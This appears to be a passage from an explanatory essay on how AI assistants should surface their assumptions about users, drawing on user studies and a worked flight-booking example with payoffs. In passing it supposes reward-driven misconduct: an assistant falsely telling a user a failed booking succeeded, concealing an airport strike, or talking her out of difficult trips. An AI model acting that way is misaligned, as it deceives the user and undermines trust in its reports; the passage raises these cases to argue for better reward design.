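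Showing the user an assumption works like asking a question with the answer already filled in, because she has to act only if the assumption is wrong. Suppose again that a question lowers her payoff by 2 and the assistant is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If reading the assumption lowers her payoff by 0.2 and correcting a wrong one lowers it by another 2, showing the assumption lowers it by 0.4 on average, a fifth as much as always asking.

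But she may not read the display carefully. If she overlooks half of the wrong assumptions and each one causes a loss of 50, the average loss rises to 2.8, and a question would have been better. If each causes a loss of only 10, the average is 0.8 and the display is still better. The assistant should therefore use a display for small matters and ask a question that she has to answer when more is at stake. It also shouldn't treat her silence as agreement, since she may not have looked.

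Deciding which belief to show can be hard. To stop teachers from repeating lessons, Mirenzi and Admoni have the robot show a teacher what it knows by presenting two movements and marking the one it thinks is better. The robot can choose a pair that summarises its whole belief, or one that corrects what it thinks she has got wrong about that belief. In a simple illustration, the teacher's estimate of the robot's belief is two bits out of date. The correction removes the full two bits of error, while the summary removes only 0.68.

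They tested both with 101 people, who took turns with a simulated second teacher. The learner ended up closer to the true reward with corrections than with summaries or no information. But when the researchers counted only the improvement from the participants' own lessons, corrections did better than no information but not better than summaries. The evidence is therefore good for giving teachers some information, and weaker for tailoring it to what they are likely to have misunderstood. Tailoring also requires a model of what the teacher believes, and that model can be wrong.

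People don't want to see or share everything. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws conclusions about people from their ChatGPT histories, and showed 18 regular users 215 conclusions about themselves. Participants were mostly curious and rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but 14 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. They judged 166 conclusions accurate but thought 23 of those weren't useful for the system to know. Other conclusions were wrong. For example, the tool treated something one participant had asked for once as a habit.

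Participants wanted to correct some of the assistant's conclusions about them and to restrict who could use others. They were fairly comfortable letting the company that ran the assistant use these conclusions (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with use by advertisers (2.58) or by outside services acting on their behalf (2.34). The study is small and didn't test whether corrections led to better help. It suggests showing users the beliefs that affect the current task, letting them change or delete each one, and keeping the rest available for those who want to see them.

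Users also need an easy way to volunteer preferences that the assistant hasn't displayed. Emmons and colleagues' theorem about free communication gives another reason to provide one, because an assistant that can learn a user's preferences from a message has less reason to learn them by controlling what the user sees.

### An assistant that books travel

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book her a flight to Lisbon. A flight with a change costs £180 and a direct one costs £260. Avoiding the change is worth either £150 or £30 to her, and the assistant doesn't know which. Compared with the cheaper flight, the direct one leaves her £70 better off if avoiding the change is worth £150, and £50 worse off if it is worth £30.

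The designer first has to choose the reward. Suppose an assistant books flights and is rewarded according to the user's rating at the end of the chat. If the payment fails, the assistant may get the highest reward by telling her that everything is booked. The designer should instead base the reward on the airline's record, which shows whether she has a ticket for the right day. The assistant then has a reason to report the failure, because she can try another card while there are still seats.

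If this reward counts a cancelled trip as a failure, the assistant has a reason to keep quiet about an airport strike. If it doesn't, the assistant can avoid difficult bookings by talking her out of them. Someone would have to review a sample of cancelled trips to see whether the advice was sound, which takes time and raises privacy concerns.

The assistant must then decide whether to ask about the direct flight. She flew direct on nine of her last ten trips, so it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that avoiding a change is worth £150 to her. Knowing for certain would be worth £5. She is in a meeting, and an interruption would cost her £8. If the airlines will hold both fares until the evening for free, the assistant can wait and ask her then, when a question costs only £1:

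| What the assistant does | Average gain over booking the cheaper flight |
|---|---|
| Books the direct flight without asking | £58 |
| Interrupts the meeting to ask | £55 |
| Holds both fares and asks in the evening | £62 |

If fares couldn't be held, a bonus of more than £3 per question would make the assistant interrupt her to her disadvantage. The designer should leave out the bonus and track how often she regrets a flight the assistant chose without asking. If a wrong choice loses her £50 and a question costs £1, the assistant should ask whenever its real chance of error is above 2 per cent.

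When she opens the chat that evening, she sees that the assistant expects her to pay £80 more for a direct flight, based on her last ten trips. She notices that her employer paid for eight of them, all direct. Of the two she paid for herself, one was direct and one wasn't. That puts the probability that she would pay the extra £80 at 50 per cent instead of 90. Her answer would then have been worth £25, enough to justify interrupting the meeting. The assistant couldn't have known this, because it had misread its evidence. She marks the eight flights as work trips, which will also improve its guesses about her next holiday.

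The assistant should show her this assumption but not pass it on to the airline, which could raise the fare if it knew she would pay £150 to avoid a change. The assistant may also have guessed her income from the hotels she looks at. It needn't mention this guess while she is choosing a flight, but she should be able to find and delete it.

A box where she can type the most she would pay to avoid a change lets her tell the assistant directly. If the amount could be anything up to £160, the assistant would need four yes-or-no questions to find it to within £10, but she only has to type it once. She may not know the figure exactly, so the assistant should treat it as an estimate and revise it if her choices keep contradicting it. She also has to trust the assistant. If its owner earns a commission on expensive tickets, she has a reason to type a lower figure than the true one. The owner would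 then have to give up the commission, or at least keep it out of the assistant's reward, because a better box can't make her and the assistant share a reward again.

After the trip, she gives her hotel one star. She slept well there, but she doesn't want the assistant to book the same chain every time. A literal assistant would conclude that she disliked her stay, and a pragmatic one might mistake a genuine complaint for a request for variety. The form should therefore ask separately whether she enjoyed her stay and whether she would like similar hotels in future, even though the second question takes her a few more seconds.

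If her employer used the assistant for all its staff, the assistant might use their ratings to set a single limit on hotel prices. Employees who wanted better hotels could then exaggerate, so the median of their preferred limits would be a safer choice than the average, which is easier to manipulate. But the median would ignore how badly an employee who uses a wheelchair needs a more expensive room, so the employer would have to allow exceptions.

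Finally, the assistant should ask her to confirm the flight, date and price before it buys a nonrefundable ticket. This should be a fixed rule, because an assistant with a wrong prior may assign no value to asking. She will have to confirm every such booking, including the correct ones.
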